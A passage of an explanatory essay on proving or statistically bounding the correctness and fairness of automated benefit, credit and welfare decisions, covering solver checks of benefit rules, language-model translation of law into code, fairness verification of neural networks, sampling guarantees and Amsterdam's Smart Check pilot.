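Earning one more leaves the household 149 worse off, and it would need to earn 1,650 to get back to where it was. The drop also affects people well below the threshold. Someone on 1,300 who gets a raise to 1,510 ends up 40 worse off. A tester who tried only incomes of 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 would see the total rise each time and miss the drop.

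The fault is in the rule. The program does exactly what the rule requires, so a proof of conformity would succeed. If the legislature let the payment keep falling until it reached zero at 1,800, the solver would find no violation, which would prove the property for every income. Withdrawing 80% of income above 1,000 would also satisfy the property and still end the benefit at 1,500, but a household on 1,500 would lose 150 a month.

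Merigoux, Monat and Gaie ran this kind of search on a simplified model of French income tax and several benefits, covering tenants whose only income is wages. They looked for households that kept very little of a pay rise. The solver found an unmarried couple with two teenage children and one earner, whose pay rose by €3,000 a year. The couple's tax rose by €810, and they lost €1,320 in in-work benefit and an €806 school allowance. They kept €64, about 2% of the pay rise. Several rules combined to cause this, so someone checking each benefit separately would probably have missed it.

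If the solver finds a household, anyone can check it by entering its details into the official calculators, which agreed with the model to within a euro or two. The answer that no such household exists is less reliable because it depends on the encoding having no bugs. The searches took hours and tens of gigabytes of memory, and even a cut-down version of the real tax program was too large for the solver.

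Goutagny and colleagues developed a less demanding method for Catala programs. Their tool runs the program on one invented household, records the conditions that decided the result, and has a solver find another household that would send the program down a different path. On French housing benefits, whose encoding runs to 19,655 lines, it produced 186,390 test households in under seven hours of computing time. The tool finds households for which two exceptions conflict or no rule applies. But when the program gives an amount, a lawyer still has to check whether it is correct.

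Date calculations can be ambiguous. One month after 31 January could mean the last day of February or the first of March. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) describes how the Catala compiler can extract a program's date calculations and pass them to an analyser, which tries to prove that rounding up or down gives the same result. If the results differ, someone has to find out which reading the law supports.

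### Language models as translators

Encoding rules by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have begun using language models to do it. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala code that was syntactically valid 88.8% of the time. That figure measures only whether the code follows Catala's grammar, so a program that wrongly halved everyone's allowance could still count as valid.

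Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, tested whether the answers were right. They worked from US tax forms and their instructions, which are more concrete than statutes, and had models write a function for each box on a form. When a box came out wrong on a set of practice returns, the model rewrote that function. The final program had more than 10,000 lines of Lean, and with GPT-6 it got every box right on 51 returns that accountants had written and the system had never seen. GPT-6 working out the returns directly, with web search, got 66% of them completely right. (The published percentages fit 40 returns for the programs and 50 for the unaided model, so the comparison may be slightly uneven.)

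Most of the gain seems to come from having the model write a program at all. GPT-6 reached 95% by translating the forms in one pass, and 100% when it was simply allowed to debug its own code. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse with the box-by-box method (85%) than with ordinary debugging (95%). Although the program is in Lean, the evidence is agreement on test returns, which Han and colleagues say does not show equivalence for every possible taxpayer.

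A model can also translate an agency's explanation for a decision into logic. California counties must send a notice explaining each decision about CalFresh, the state's food benefit. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) used OpenAI's o1 model to turn the state's eligibility manual into logical rules and each notice's explanation into the same vocabulary. A solver then checked whether the rules, facts, explanation and decision could all be true together.

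In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high. It counted $728.11 a month in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, and the limit in the study was $2,082. The solver found the explanation consistent with the rules. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the same explanation, the solver detected the contradiction and identified the rule on gross income.

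They did the same with 50 cases, which gave 100 tests, and report that the solver was right 97.7% of the time. It was worse at identifying which rule a faulty explanation broke. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly named rules and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

However, reversing a decision creates an obvious contradiction, and each case depended on a single rule. The study did not test for errors that a real notice might contain, such as an outdated limit or an overlooked exception. Using one model to translate both the manual and the notices adds another risk, because if it mistranslates a term the same way in both, the translations will agree despite the error. The study also did not measure how often the counties' decisions were right.

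Heydari and Leowald propose going further by having a language model translate the law into an extended version of Catala. A small checking program would accept or reject the result, and the rejections would help train the model. They have not benchmarked the design. They write that the checker verifies that the translation is correct, but they also concede that the translated program might encode the wrong rule. This is possible because the checker works only on the code and on whatever tests and constraints people have supplied. They reply that a language model that decides cases directly can also misread the law, invent facts or get the arithmetic wrong. That is a good reason to prefer their design to an unchecked model, but it doesn't make the translation correct.

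### What these proofs take as given

A proof about the rules takes the facts in the record as given. In the San Diego case, the man's unemployment benefit alone was below the $2,082 limit, so his wages took him over it. The county had estimated those wages by assuming he would work 14 hours a week at $12 an hour. He did not dispute the estimate, but the solver would have found the explanation consistent even if the estimate had been wrong.

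The estimate also depended on an open term, because California's rules require counties to count income that a recipient "reasonably anticipates" and no formula determines what is reasonable. Programmers can give the term its own field for an official to fill in, then prove properties of every calculation that uses it, but the proof doesn't cover the official's judgement. Heydari and Leowald argue that such terms become more definite as courts decide cases, because each ruling can become another rule. This probably helps less with benefits, since few people will go to court over a small monthly sum.

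A mistaken reading of the law is harder to notice, because the code can carry it out perfectly. If an agency counts income before tax when the statute means income after tax, the program can pass every check and underpay thousands of people. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a rule that had no basis in law, so proving that the software followed the rule would not have helped. As a partial remedy, two teams can encode the statute separately and have a solver search for a household that their programs would pay different amounts. A similar comparison, done by hand, revealed the error in the French simulator. But if both teams rely on the same mistaken official guidance, the solver may prove that their programs always agree even though both are wrong.

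## Proofs about models trained on data

A statute states what a program should output, but no text states what score a fraud model should give a particular claimant. For trained models, researchers therefore mostly try to prove how one output relates to another. The usual target is individual fairness. Let M be the model, and give every field i that is not a protected trait such as race or sex a margin εᵢ. M is individually fair if this holds for every pair of possible applicants x and x′:

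if x and x′ differ in a protected trait, and |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every other field i, then M(x) = M(x′).

If all the margins are zero, the two applicants must match exactly apart from the protected trait.

Testing can find a violation but cannot rule one out. A tester can change an applicant's race and run the model again, but this checks only one pair of applicants. A well-known German credit dataset has 1,000 real borrowers, but its 20 fields allow more than 435 trillion different ones, according to *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024). Checking them all at a million a second would take almost 14 years.

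A proof also has to consider two runs of the model at once, because either approving or refusing an applicant may be fine, so no single output breaks the rule. In *CertiFair*, Khedr and Shoukry (2022) join two copies of the network, feed one applicant to each, and add an output that is 0 if the decisions agree and 1 if they differ. An ordinary verifier can then search for a pair of applicants that makes this output 1.

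The margins mean that everyone must get the same decision, whatever their income. Suppose a lender counts monthly incomes within €10 of each other as similar. A man on €1,000 and a woman on €1,010 must then get the same decision, and so must that woman and a man on €1,020. The same step can be repeated across all incomes, so any model that uses income will break the rule somewhere near its cut-off. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) avoids this with a weaker formula that requires equal decisions only where the model is confident about one of the two applicants, so borderline applicants lose the protection.

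### Fairify, on a score with one neuron

Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, built a tool that checks individual fairness in networks that someone has already trained. An invented fraud score with two features is enough to show how it works. Let r be the number of late reports a claimant made last year, from 0 to 10, and let g be 1 for people born abroad and 0 for everyone else. The score has a single neuron, which computes

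max(0, r + 2g − 5),

and the agency flags anyone who scores above 1. The neuron outputs zero, or "does not fire", whenever the sum inside it is zero or less.

Fairify first divides the input space into regions, say r from 0 to 3 and r from 4 to 10, then works out the largest sum the neuron can receive in each. In the lower region this is 3 + 2 − 5 = 0, so the neuron can never fire there and Fairify removes it. Everyone in that region scores 0, which proves the region fair. In the upper region the sum can reach 7, so Fairify keeps the neuron.

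Finally, Fairify gives the remaining region to an SMT solver, the kind of program that searched for faults in benefit rules. The solver looks for a value of r at which the agency would flag a person born abroad but not an otherwise identical person born in the country:

max(0, r − 3) > 1 and max(0, r − 5) ≤ 1.

The first condition needs r > 4 and the second needs r ≤ 6, so r = 5 is a counterexample. With five late reports, the person born abroad scores 2 and the other scores 0.

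Removing neurons reduces the number of cases to check, since each neuron that may or may not fire doubles that number, and n neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. If the solver has no answer after 100 seconds, Fairify also removes neurons that stayed inactive for 1,000 simulated applicants and seem unlikely to fire. Because this step is a guess, the result holds only for the smaller network. Biswas and Rajan suggest that the developer deploy that network instead of the original.

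### What the searches found

Biswas and Rajan collected 25 networks from earlier papers and from Kaggle, a site where people share data and code. The networks had 10 to 318 neurons and predicted credit risk in Germany, incomes in the US census or responses to a Portuguese bank's marketing. An ordinary solver, with 30 hours for each network, settled only one. Fairify found counterexamples in 19 within its 30-minute limit and left six undecided. With more time and smaller regions it found counterexamples in three of those six. It did not prove any network fair. (The paper counts a network as "verified" once the tool finds a violation, so "19 out of 25 models were verified" is worse news than it sounds.)

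The counts by region are more informative. In the first run, Fairify reached 3,020 of about 197,000 regions. It proved 1,735 of them fair, found counterexamples in 1,151 and left 134 undecided. Some of the fairness proofs hold only for a slimmed-down version of the network. In one German credit network, 199 of the 201 regions were fair, so a developer could look for the problem in the other two.

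Some of the counterexamples describe unlikely people, so the violations are real but may never affect anyone. One pair was two 89-year-olds who worked 59 hours a week and were identical except for one protected trait. The census data also record education twice, as a category and as a number. In the region that contained this pair, the two education entries could vary separately, so the region included people whose records contradict themselves.

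Kim and colleagues made the search much faster by calculating a range of possible scores for each group in each region. A region is fair if both ranges are on the same side of the cut-off, and unfair throughout if they are on opposite sides. Otherwise, their tool splits the region and tries again. It found counterexamples in all 32 networks they tried, including versions of Fairify's 25. The largest had 10,000 neurons and predicted reoffending from six fields in the COMPAS data. The tool took 101 seconds to prove that this network was fair to 97.6% of possible defendants and unfair to the remaining 2.4%. On the census networks, the share it could prove fair was as low as 19%.

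Every possible person counts equally in these percentages. In the one-neuron example, the score is fair at nine of the eleven values of r, or 82%. But if half of all claimants had five or six late reports, the decision would depend on birthplace for that half.

### Proofs over an assumed population

A group fairness property might require the model to approve men and women at rates within ten percentage points of each other. These rates depend on who applies, so the prover has to assume a population.

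FairSquare (Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2017) takes a mathematical description of the population and calculates the rates by numerical integration. According to Khedr and Shoukry, this does not scale well to neural networks. FairSquare's successor, VeriFair (2019), samples from the population instead and can handle large networks, but its guarantee is probabilistic.

*Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2022) also uses integration, but applies it to neural networks. The method calculates exactly which inputs the network accepts, divides the input space into a grid and weights each cell by how common people with those inputs are. It works only for a few continuous fields, because 11 continuous fields with ten steps each would produce a grid of 100 billion cells.

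The assumed population can be badly wrong. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness*, use sampling to build a simpler probabilistic model of the network, which they then check. Unless the user supplies a real distribution, they sample uniformly, so 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week are as common as 40-year-olds who work 40. (Choosing which rate to equalise is a separate problem, since several of them conflict.)

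### Training a network to pass

Since ordinary training rarely produces a network that passes, researchers have also changed the training. Khedr and Shoukry added a penalty based on an upper limit for how far the scores of two similar people could differ. They then ran their verifier on each region of the input space. These are the results for pairs that differ only in a protected trait:

| Dataset | Regions proved fair, ordinary training | Regions proved fair, with penalty | Accuracy, ordinary → with penalty |
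|---|---|---|---|
| US census incomes | 1.8% | 97.9% | 84.6% → 82.3% |
| German credit | 14.8% | 92.6% | 75.3% → 72.7% |
| COMPAS | 47.2% | 100% | 68.3% → 65.1% |
| Law school | 34.2% | 70.1% | 87.6% → 84.9% |

Only the COMPAS network was fair everywhere. All four networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons. The experiments also showed why the proof has to cover the whole input space. In one test on the census data, the verifier found no violations near the training records but could prove only 66% of regions fair.

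Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, try to avoid checking the finished network. They start from a network with weights close to zero, which Fairify can prove fair in 2 to 38 minutes because it does almost nothing. During training they randomly replace some people's protected traits, choosing the probability so that, on average, the updates do not make the network use the trait. On six datasets, accuracy fell by at most about half a percentage point, except on COMPAS, where it fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. Training on the census data took 122 seconds, about 2% longer than usual.

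Zhang and Sun's central theorem is that each update is *expected* to keep the network fair, so their description of the result as a formal guarantee for every input seems too strong. A particular update uses a random sample and may leave a small weight on the protected trait, which could change the decision for someone very close to the cut-off. They switched the protected traits of people in the test data and found that no decision changed, but they did not run Fairify on the trained networks. A developer could get exactly equal treatment for people who differ only in the trait more simply, by leaving it out of the model's inputs.

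Newer methods give firmer proofs of more limited claims about the network. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) confines the output of a complicated network between two much simpler functions, so the verifier can ignore the complicated part. If training succeeds, the proof limits how far the score can move for any possible input when only protected traits change, though even a small movement can take someone across a cut-off. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a biased network so that it is provably fair to everyone similar to a chosen set of people. Measured unfairness across the rest of the input space fell by about 93%, but that reduction is not proven.

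The largest trained network with a completed check for individual fairness still appears to be the 10,000-neuron network from 2024. If its ten layers are equal in size, it has about nine million weights, slightly more than the 8.4 million in the largest network that Zhang and Sun trained. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) calculates upper and lower bounds on the unfairness of tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees and are common in credit scoring. It leaves larger ensembles to future work.

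### A model that ignores ethnicity but uses postcode

Suppose the agency replaces birthplace in the one-neuron score with p, which is 1 for postcodes in the north of the city and 0 elsewhere. The score is now max(0, r + 2p − 5), and ethnicity is not an input. Two claimants who differ only in ethnicity have identical inputs, so they always get the same result, which proves that the model passes the individual fairness check.

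Suppose that 80% of the city's ethnic minority claimants live in the north, and 20% of the others do. Among people with five or six late reports, the agency flags everyone in the north and nobody elsewhere, so it flags 80% of the minority and 20% of the others. The proof is still correct. Khedr and Shoukry warn that leaving out a protected trait does not prevent discrimination, because other fields can reveal the trait, and Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues give the same warning.

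A group fairness proof can detect this, but only if the assumed population includes the link between ethnicity and postcode. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues include a measure that applies the same acceptance criteria to both groups and compares the rates. With that link included, the difference for claimants with five or six late reports would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the prover instead samples every combination equally, half of each group lives in the north, so the rates are equal and the model passes again.

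The agency could also declare postcode a protected trait, and the solver would then find r = 5 immediately. But postcode may have a legitimate use, for example if a housing benefit depends on local rents. Most fields are related to ethnicity to some extent, and a model that could use none of them could not distinguish between claimants. Someone has to decide which uses are acceptable, because a verifier can only enforce that decision.

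### Who chooses what counts as similar

In these studies, the researchers chose the protected traits and the margins. In practice, the developer would probably choose them. Biswas and Rajan suggest that two people whose ages differ by five years might count as similar. Khedr and Shoukry tried margins between 2% and 10% of each field's range. If working hours run from 1 to 100 a week, the widest margin treats someone with a 30-hour job as similar to someone with a 39-hour job. A lender might object to a margin that wide, but an applicant just outside a narrower one would have no protection.

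Choices that seem technical can also hide discrimination. Kim and colleagues reduced race in the COMPAS data to "white" and "non-white", as earlier work had done. A proof about a model with that input could not show whether black and Hispanic defendants would get different results if the model received their actual race. The legislature or a regulator should choose the categories and margins, as with the ceiling on wrongful decisions, and publish them so that claimants can object.

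The benchmark data are also much tidier than an agency's files. Khedr and Shoukry dropped rows or columns with missing values, but a caseworker can't drop a claimant who left a box empty. The census task is to guess whether someone earns more than $50,000, which is not a decision anyone makes about a person. Real files contain letters, corrections and several years of history. Other software turns these into numbers before the model runs, and a proof about the network does not cover that software.

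### Why the proofs do not reach language models

No comparable proof appears to exist for a language model that reads a case file. One obstacle is size, since large language models have billions of weights. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge for verifiers, even for properties simpler than fairness.

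A faster verifier would still need a formula to check. A computer can change the entry for ethnicity in a table and leave everything else alone, but in an asylum interview, a person's ethnicity may affect their name, language, the places they mention and the reason they fled. Nobody can list every transcript that differs only in ethnicity. Two claims that differ in ethnicity often should not get the same result anyway, because one ethnic group may face persecution where another does not. Biswas and Rajan accept that models trained on natural language would need a different approach.

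A language model's output is also harder to compare. A fraud model either flags someone or does not, whereas two summaries can use different words and be equally fair, or differ by one missing sentence that decides the case. An agency could have the language model fill in a fixed form and then prove that the software deciding from the form is fair. That proof would be useful, but it would not rule out the language model recording the same injury as "severe" for one claimant and "moderate" for another.

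## Statistical guarantees from checked cases

When nobody can prove a property for every input, an agency can still check a random sample of real decisions for errors and calculate how high the overall error rate could plausibly be. This gives a statistical guarantee that the error rate is below a stated limit, with a stated confidence. Nobody has to look inside the model, so the method works both for a score with one neuron and for a language model that reads case files.

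### How many cases to check

Suppose an agency wants to show that its software wrongly refuses fewer than 5% of entitled claimants. It draws n entitled claimants at random, and investigators who have not seen the software's decisions work out what each claimant should have received. The software wrongly refused 3% of the sample. The true rate could still be 5% or more, because the sample may by chance include too few of the wrongly refused claimants.

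Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of that much luck. The probability that the error rate in a random sample is at least t below the true rate is at most

e^(−2nt²).

Here t is 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 3,745.

Because t is squared, halving the gap between the observed rate and the limit quadruples the number of cases needed. If the investigators had found 4% wrongful refusals, the agency would need 14,979 cases.

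The calculation is simpler when the sample contains no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of n correct decisions in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 0.05 at n = 59. But even good software will often fail such a small test. With a true error rate of 3%, it would decide all 59 cases correctly only about one time in six.

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many cases because it holds for any loss with a known maximum, including amounts of money. When each decision is either right or wrong, the agency can use exact binomial probabilities instead, and could then certify an error rate below 5% after finding 12 errors in 400 cases.

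The 95% means that software with an error rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that this software's error rate is below the limit. The agency therefore has to fix the sample size and the limit in advance and test only once. If it kept drawing new samples of 59 until one had no errors, software with a true error rate of 5% would have about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

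The agency must also investigate more cases than these figures show, because it does not know who is entitled until it investigates. If four in five claimants are entitled, it must investigate about 4,700 to find 3,745. Investigators make mistakes too. If they overlook half of the wrongful refusals, an observed rate of 3% means the true rate is 6%.

A low overall rate of wrongful refusals can also hide a high rate in one group. If the software wrongly refuses 30% of a group that makes up 5% of claimants, and 1.6% of everyone else, the overall rate is still about 3%. Each group therefore needs its own sample, and eight groups need 29,960 cases in total. For 95% confidence that all eight limits hold at once, the agency can divide the 5% risk of error equally among the groups. This raises the total to more than 50,000 cases, or 6,344 per group, and some groups will have fewer than 6,344 members.

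### Seldonian algorithms

A test of the finished model does not help a developer whose model fails it. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed building the test into the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines the forbidden behaviour, and the algorithm has to satisfy

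Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the data, a is the learning algorithm and a(D) is the model it produces. The function g measures the forbidden behaviour, and any value above zero is unacceptable. For example, g could be the rate of wrongful refusals minus 0.05. The user also chooses δ, the highest acceptable chance of getting a model that breaks the limit. The user does not need to know which models are safe.

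The probability describes the algorithm, because a finished model either breaks the limit or does not. An algorithm that tries many models will probably find some that look safe by luck. Thomas and colleagues point out that the chance of choosing an unsafe model can be as high as δ times the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and a δ of 5%, that chance can reach 100%, so the user may have no protection.

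A Seldonian algorithm can avoid this by using one part of the data to propose a single model and the other part only to test it. If the test part contains 3,745 entitled claimants and the limit is 5%, the model passes with up to 112 wrongful refusals. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". According to *AI Safety*, the UMass Amherst researchers' introduction to their work, this can happen because there is too little data or because the user's demands are impossible to meet together, as some definitions of fairness are. A developer who then tries another model should test it on new cases, because repeated tests on the same cases make it more likely that a model that exceeds the limit will pass by luck.

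Exact versions use tools such as Hoeffding's inequality, which may require an impractical amount of data. "Quasi-Seldonian" versions need less data because they use approximate methods such as Student's t-test, but the assumptions of those methods may not hold, so the true chance of failure may exceed δ.

In the best-known experiment, Thomas and colleagues used nine entrance exam scores to predict the average grades of 43,303 university students over their first three semesters. Three ordinary methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, a difference of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The approximate Seldonian algorithms kept the difference within the researchers' limit of 0.05 and never returned "No Solution Found".

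A simulation by Thomas and colleagues shows why better data may not fix this kind of bias. It used 1,000 invented job applicants, half from each of two groups, with unbiased records and CVs that reflected ability plus random noise. Ordinary linear regression still underestimated the stronger group and overestimated the weaker one. This would have happened even with unlimited data, because the most accurate prediction from a noisy CV is closer to the overall average than the CV suggests.

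In later work, the researchers let users enter their own definition of unfairness, such as a difference of more than 0.1 between men's and women's miss rates. They tried five common definitions, and UMass Amherst reports that every competing method was badly unfair under at least one. The researchers also applied related algorithms to real data on loan repayment and reoffending.

They also tested the method on insulin doses, in 200 simulated trials. An ordinary learning algorithm often chose doses that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. According to Stanford News (2019), the group was not yet ready to try it on real people. The evidence is encouraging, but it comes from old records and simulations, not from an agency that used such an algorithm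 to make decisions.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, adjusts one setting of a finished model. Suppose the agency's software gives each claim a suspicion score and refuses claims above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off can only reduce the number of wrongful refusals. The agency takes n entitled claimants, counts how many the software would wrongly refuse at each cut-off, and chooses the lowest cut-off for which

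(wrongful refusals + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the next claimant as if the software will wrongly refuse them. With 999 entitled claimants and an α of 5%, the agency can accept up to 49 wrongful refusals. A Hoeffding test at 95% confidence, applied to a cut-off chosen beforehand, would allow only 11.

The agency can accept more errors because the guarantee is weaker. The next entitled claimant has at most a 5% chance of a wrongful refusal, but that chance is an average over all the samples the agency might have drawn. In nearly half of those samples, the agency would choose a cut-off with a true wrongful-refusal rate above 5%, though usually by less than a percentage point. A legislature that sets 5% as a ceiling probably wants the Hoeffding kind of guarantee.

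The method also requires that making the setting stricter never increases the loss. This fails if the agency wants to limit the share of refusals that are wrong, because a higher cut-off might remove more correct refusals than wrongful ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such cases by starting from the safest setting, loosening it gradually, and stopping as soon as the estimated risk exceeds the limit. The risk is then guaranteed to be at most α plus an allowance, which grows if the loss changes sharply with the setting or if replacing one case would change the setting much. In a test on medical answers written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, the extended method was used to remove claims in which the model had low confidence. It kept the share of false claims at or below the target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternative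 methods.

Their main method, conformal policy control, is for replacing an existing way of deciding with a new one. It assumes that the old policy is known to be safe and limits how far the new one can depart from it. If the old policy takes action a in situation x with probability π₀(a | x) and the new one with probability π₁(a | x), the agency uses probabilities proportional to

min(π₁(a | x), β × π₀(a | x)).

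Suppose the old procedure refuses 10% of a certain kind of claim and the new model would refuse 60%. With β = 2, the formula caps refusals at 20% and leaves payments at 40%. Scaling these to add up to 100% gives 33% refusals and 67% payments. To pick β, the agency starts with the smallest value, estimates the risk at each value by reweighting its old cases, and stops before the estimate exceeds the limit.

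Prinster and colleagues tried this on choosing training data and on designing sequences that resemble biological molecules. In the sequence design task, more than 80% of the uncontrolled model's proposals were soon unusable. Moderate control reduced this share and slightly improved the results. The researchers prove the guarantee for exact weights, but these require too much computation, so the experiments used estimates.

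The method fits benefit decisions less well. It could randomly give two identical claimants different results, which violates individual fairness. If the old rules never refused a certain kind of claim, the agency has no old cases from which to estimate the effect of refusing it. An agency that has never measured its caseworkers' errors also does not know whether its old procedure was safe.

### Systems that decline to decide

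Software can also lower its error rate by leaving difficult cases undecided. The error rate therefore has to be read together with coverage, the share of cases the software decides.

In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested this on automated job interviews, with answers written by a language model. The system could recommend advancing the candidate, not advancing them, or deferring the decision. Each skill had three criteria. The system recommended advancing only if it found positive evidence for all three, and not advancing if it found negative evidence for at least one. Otherwise it deferred, so leaving something out did not count as incompetence. Each piece of evidence also needed a supporting quotation. A text search confirmed that the quoted words appeared in the answer, but not that they supported the conclusion.

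The stability rule used standard, conversational and concise wordings of each answer. If all three passed an AI-assisted check for having the same meaning, the system had to give them the same recommendation, either to advance or not to advance. If it did not, it deferred all three.

| Method, on 216 test answers | Deferred | Disagreed with the reference, among decided answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score only | 62 | 3 of 154 (1.9%) |
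| Evidence rules of an earlier design | 16 | 9 of 200 (4.5%) |
| New evidence rules with quotation check | 21 | 8 of 195 (4.1%) |
| The same, with the stability rule | 32 | 7 of 184 (3.8%) |

The full system withheld 32 decisions, or about 15%. The stability rule accounted for 11 of these, ten of which had agreed with the reference answer. In each of those ten cases, the system had advanced two of the wordings but deferred the third, so the rule withheld all three. The rule had looked more useful in an earlier round, when 11 of the 26 decisions it withheld had disagreed with the reference.

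These figures cannot certify an error rate for real interviews. The reference answers came mostly from the same family of models that wrote the candidates' answers, so shared mistakes would count as agreement. The 184 decisions were also not independent, because the 216 answers came from 24 scenarios. Even if they had been independent, seven errors would only support an upper limit of about 7% on the error rate.

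The study did not build a route for the withheld cases. Alsayed writes that deferral is not the same as human oversight and that someone would need to gather more evidence, take responsibility for reassessing the case and let candidates challenge the result. That person could still decide badly. In real recruitment, a deferred candidate could lose the job because the employer fills it first. A deferred benefit claim may leave someone without money for weeks, so an agency that reports a low error rate should also report how long people wait.

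### When the sample stops matching the cases

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the checked ones. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 1% of entitled claimants with regular jobs and 9% of those with irregular hours. If a quarter of entitled claimants have irregular hours, the overall rate is 3%. If a recession raises that share to 60%, the rate becomes 5.8%, even with the same software. Separate limits for each group would still hold in this example, but not if the cases within each group changed. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for such changes and recalibrating when they occur.

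Missing outcomes are harder to deal with. Suppose a court releases 70 of every 100 defendants and 20% of those released miss their court date. Nobody knows how many of the 30 detained would have missed theirs. If the court had released everyone, the rate of missed court dates could have been anywhere from 14% to 44%, and recording more cases decided the same way would not narrow that range, however many were added. A lender can reduce the problem by lending to a random few of the applicants it would normally refuse, but a court can hardly release defendants at random. Benefits are easier because entitlement usually depends on facts that already exist, so an investigator can reopen a refused claim and find out whether the person should have been paid.

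Decisions can also change the data used for later checks. If wrongly refused claimants give up and never apply again, next year's sample will contain fewer people like them, and the measured error rate may fall while the harm continues. Raji and colleagues describe a related problem, "zombie predictions", in which a model overestimates risk because its training data predate a helpful change. For example, after a court starts sending reminders, people may miss fewer dates than a model trained on older data predicts. Raji and colleagues recommend estimating what would happen under each possible decision, but this requires assumptions about outcomes that nobody has observed.

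Even when every assumption holds, one person can learn very little from an average. An agency that wrongly refuses 5% of entitled claimants each month meets a 5% limit whether it refuses a random 5% each time or the same people every month because their employers always report wages late. Prinster and colleagues accept that their guarantee is better suited to deciding whether to deploy a system than to judging whether a particular decision is safe.

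### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran into several of these problems when it tried to build a fair welfare model. The model, Smart Check, selected welfare applications for investigation, which caseworkers had done before. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. Staff checked each flagged application before any full investigation, and a person made the final decision. But an investigation could involve bank statements and home visits, and could delay payment.

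The training data for Amsterdam's welfare fraud model did not resemble the applications it would assess. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses results that the city supplied. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

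The city chose to measure fairness by the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. This measure is practical because investigators have to check only the flagged applications. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. The city then retrained it, giving more weight to Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and less weight to non-Western ones. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. In tests, the difference by nationality almost disappeared, and the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023.

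| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live | Dutch | Women |

In live use, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The reweighting also widened an existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

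Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, which would explain the extra flags and could have been fixed easily, but it finds the reversal by nationality harder to explain. Chance may have contributed to the gap between the sexes. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, a 22% difference would mean 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. To certify a gap below one percentage point, the city would have needed thousands of applications from each sex, even if the observed gap had been zero. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the investigation that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, and wanted about 12 more months of testing.

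Amsterdam had reason to be cautious about fairness corrections. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a study completed at the city in October 2020. The study found that such formulas do not always work as promised and that much depends on the original data. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Amsterdam partly avoided this, because it found the first model's bias in a trial that did not affect applicants. But it discovered the reversal only after using the reweighted model on real applications.

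Amsterdam stopped the pilot in November 2023 and went back to its caseworkers, whose flags it had also found to be biased. The tool's entry in the city's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, now marks it as out of use. As of its last change in September 2025, the entry still described the model as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

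## Outside audits and cryptographic proofs

Amsterdam let outsiders see how its welfare model had performed. Companies have less reason to be so open, so some legislatures now require independent audits. The best-documented example is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and covers software that employers use in hiring and promotion. Employers have published few audits so far, largely because they can decide that the law does not apply to them. Even a published audit can mislead if the company knew which cases the auditor would check. Cryptographic proofs can make that kind of cheating much harder, but they cannot change which employers the law covers.

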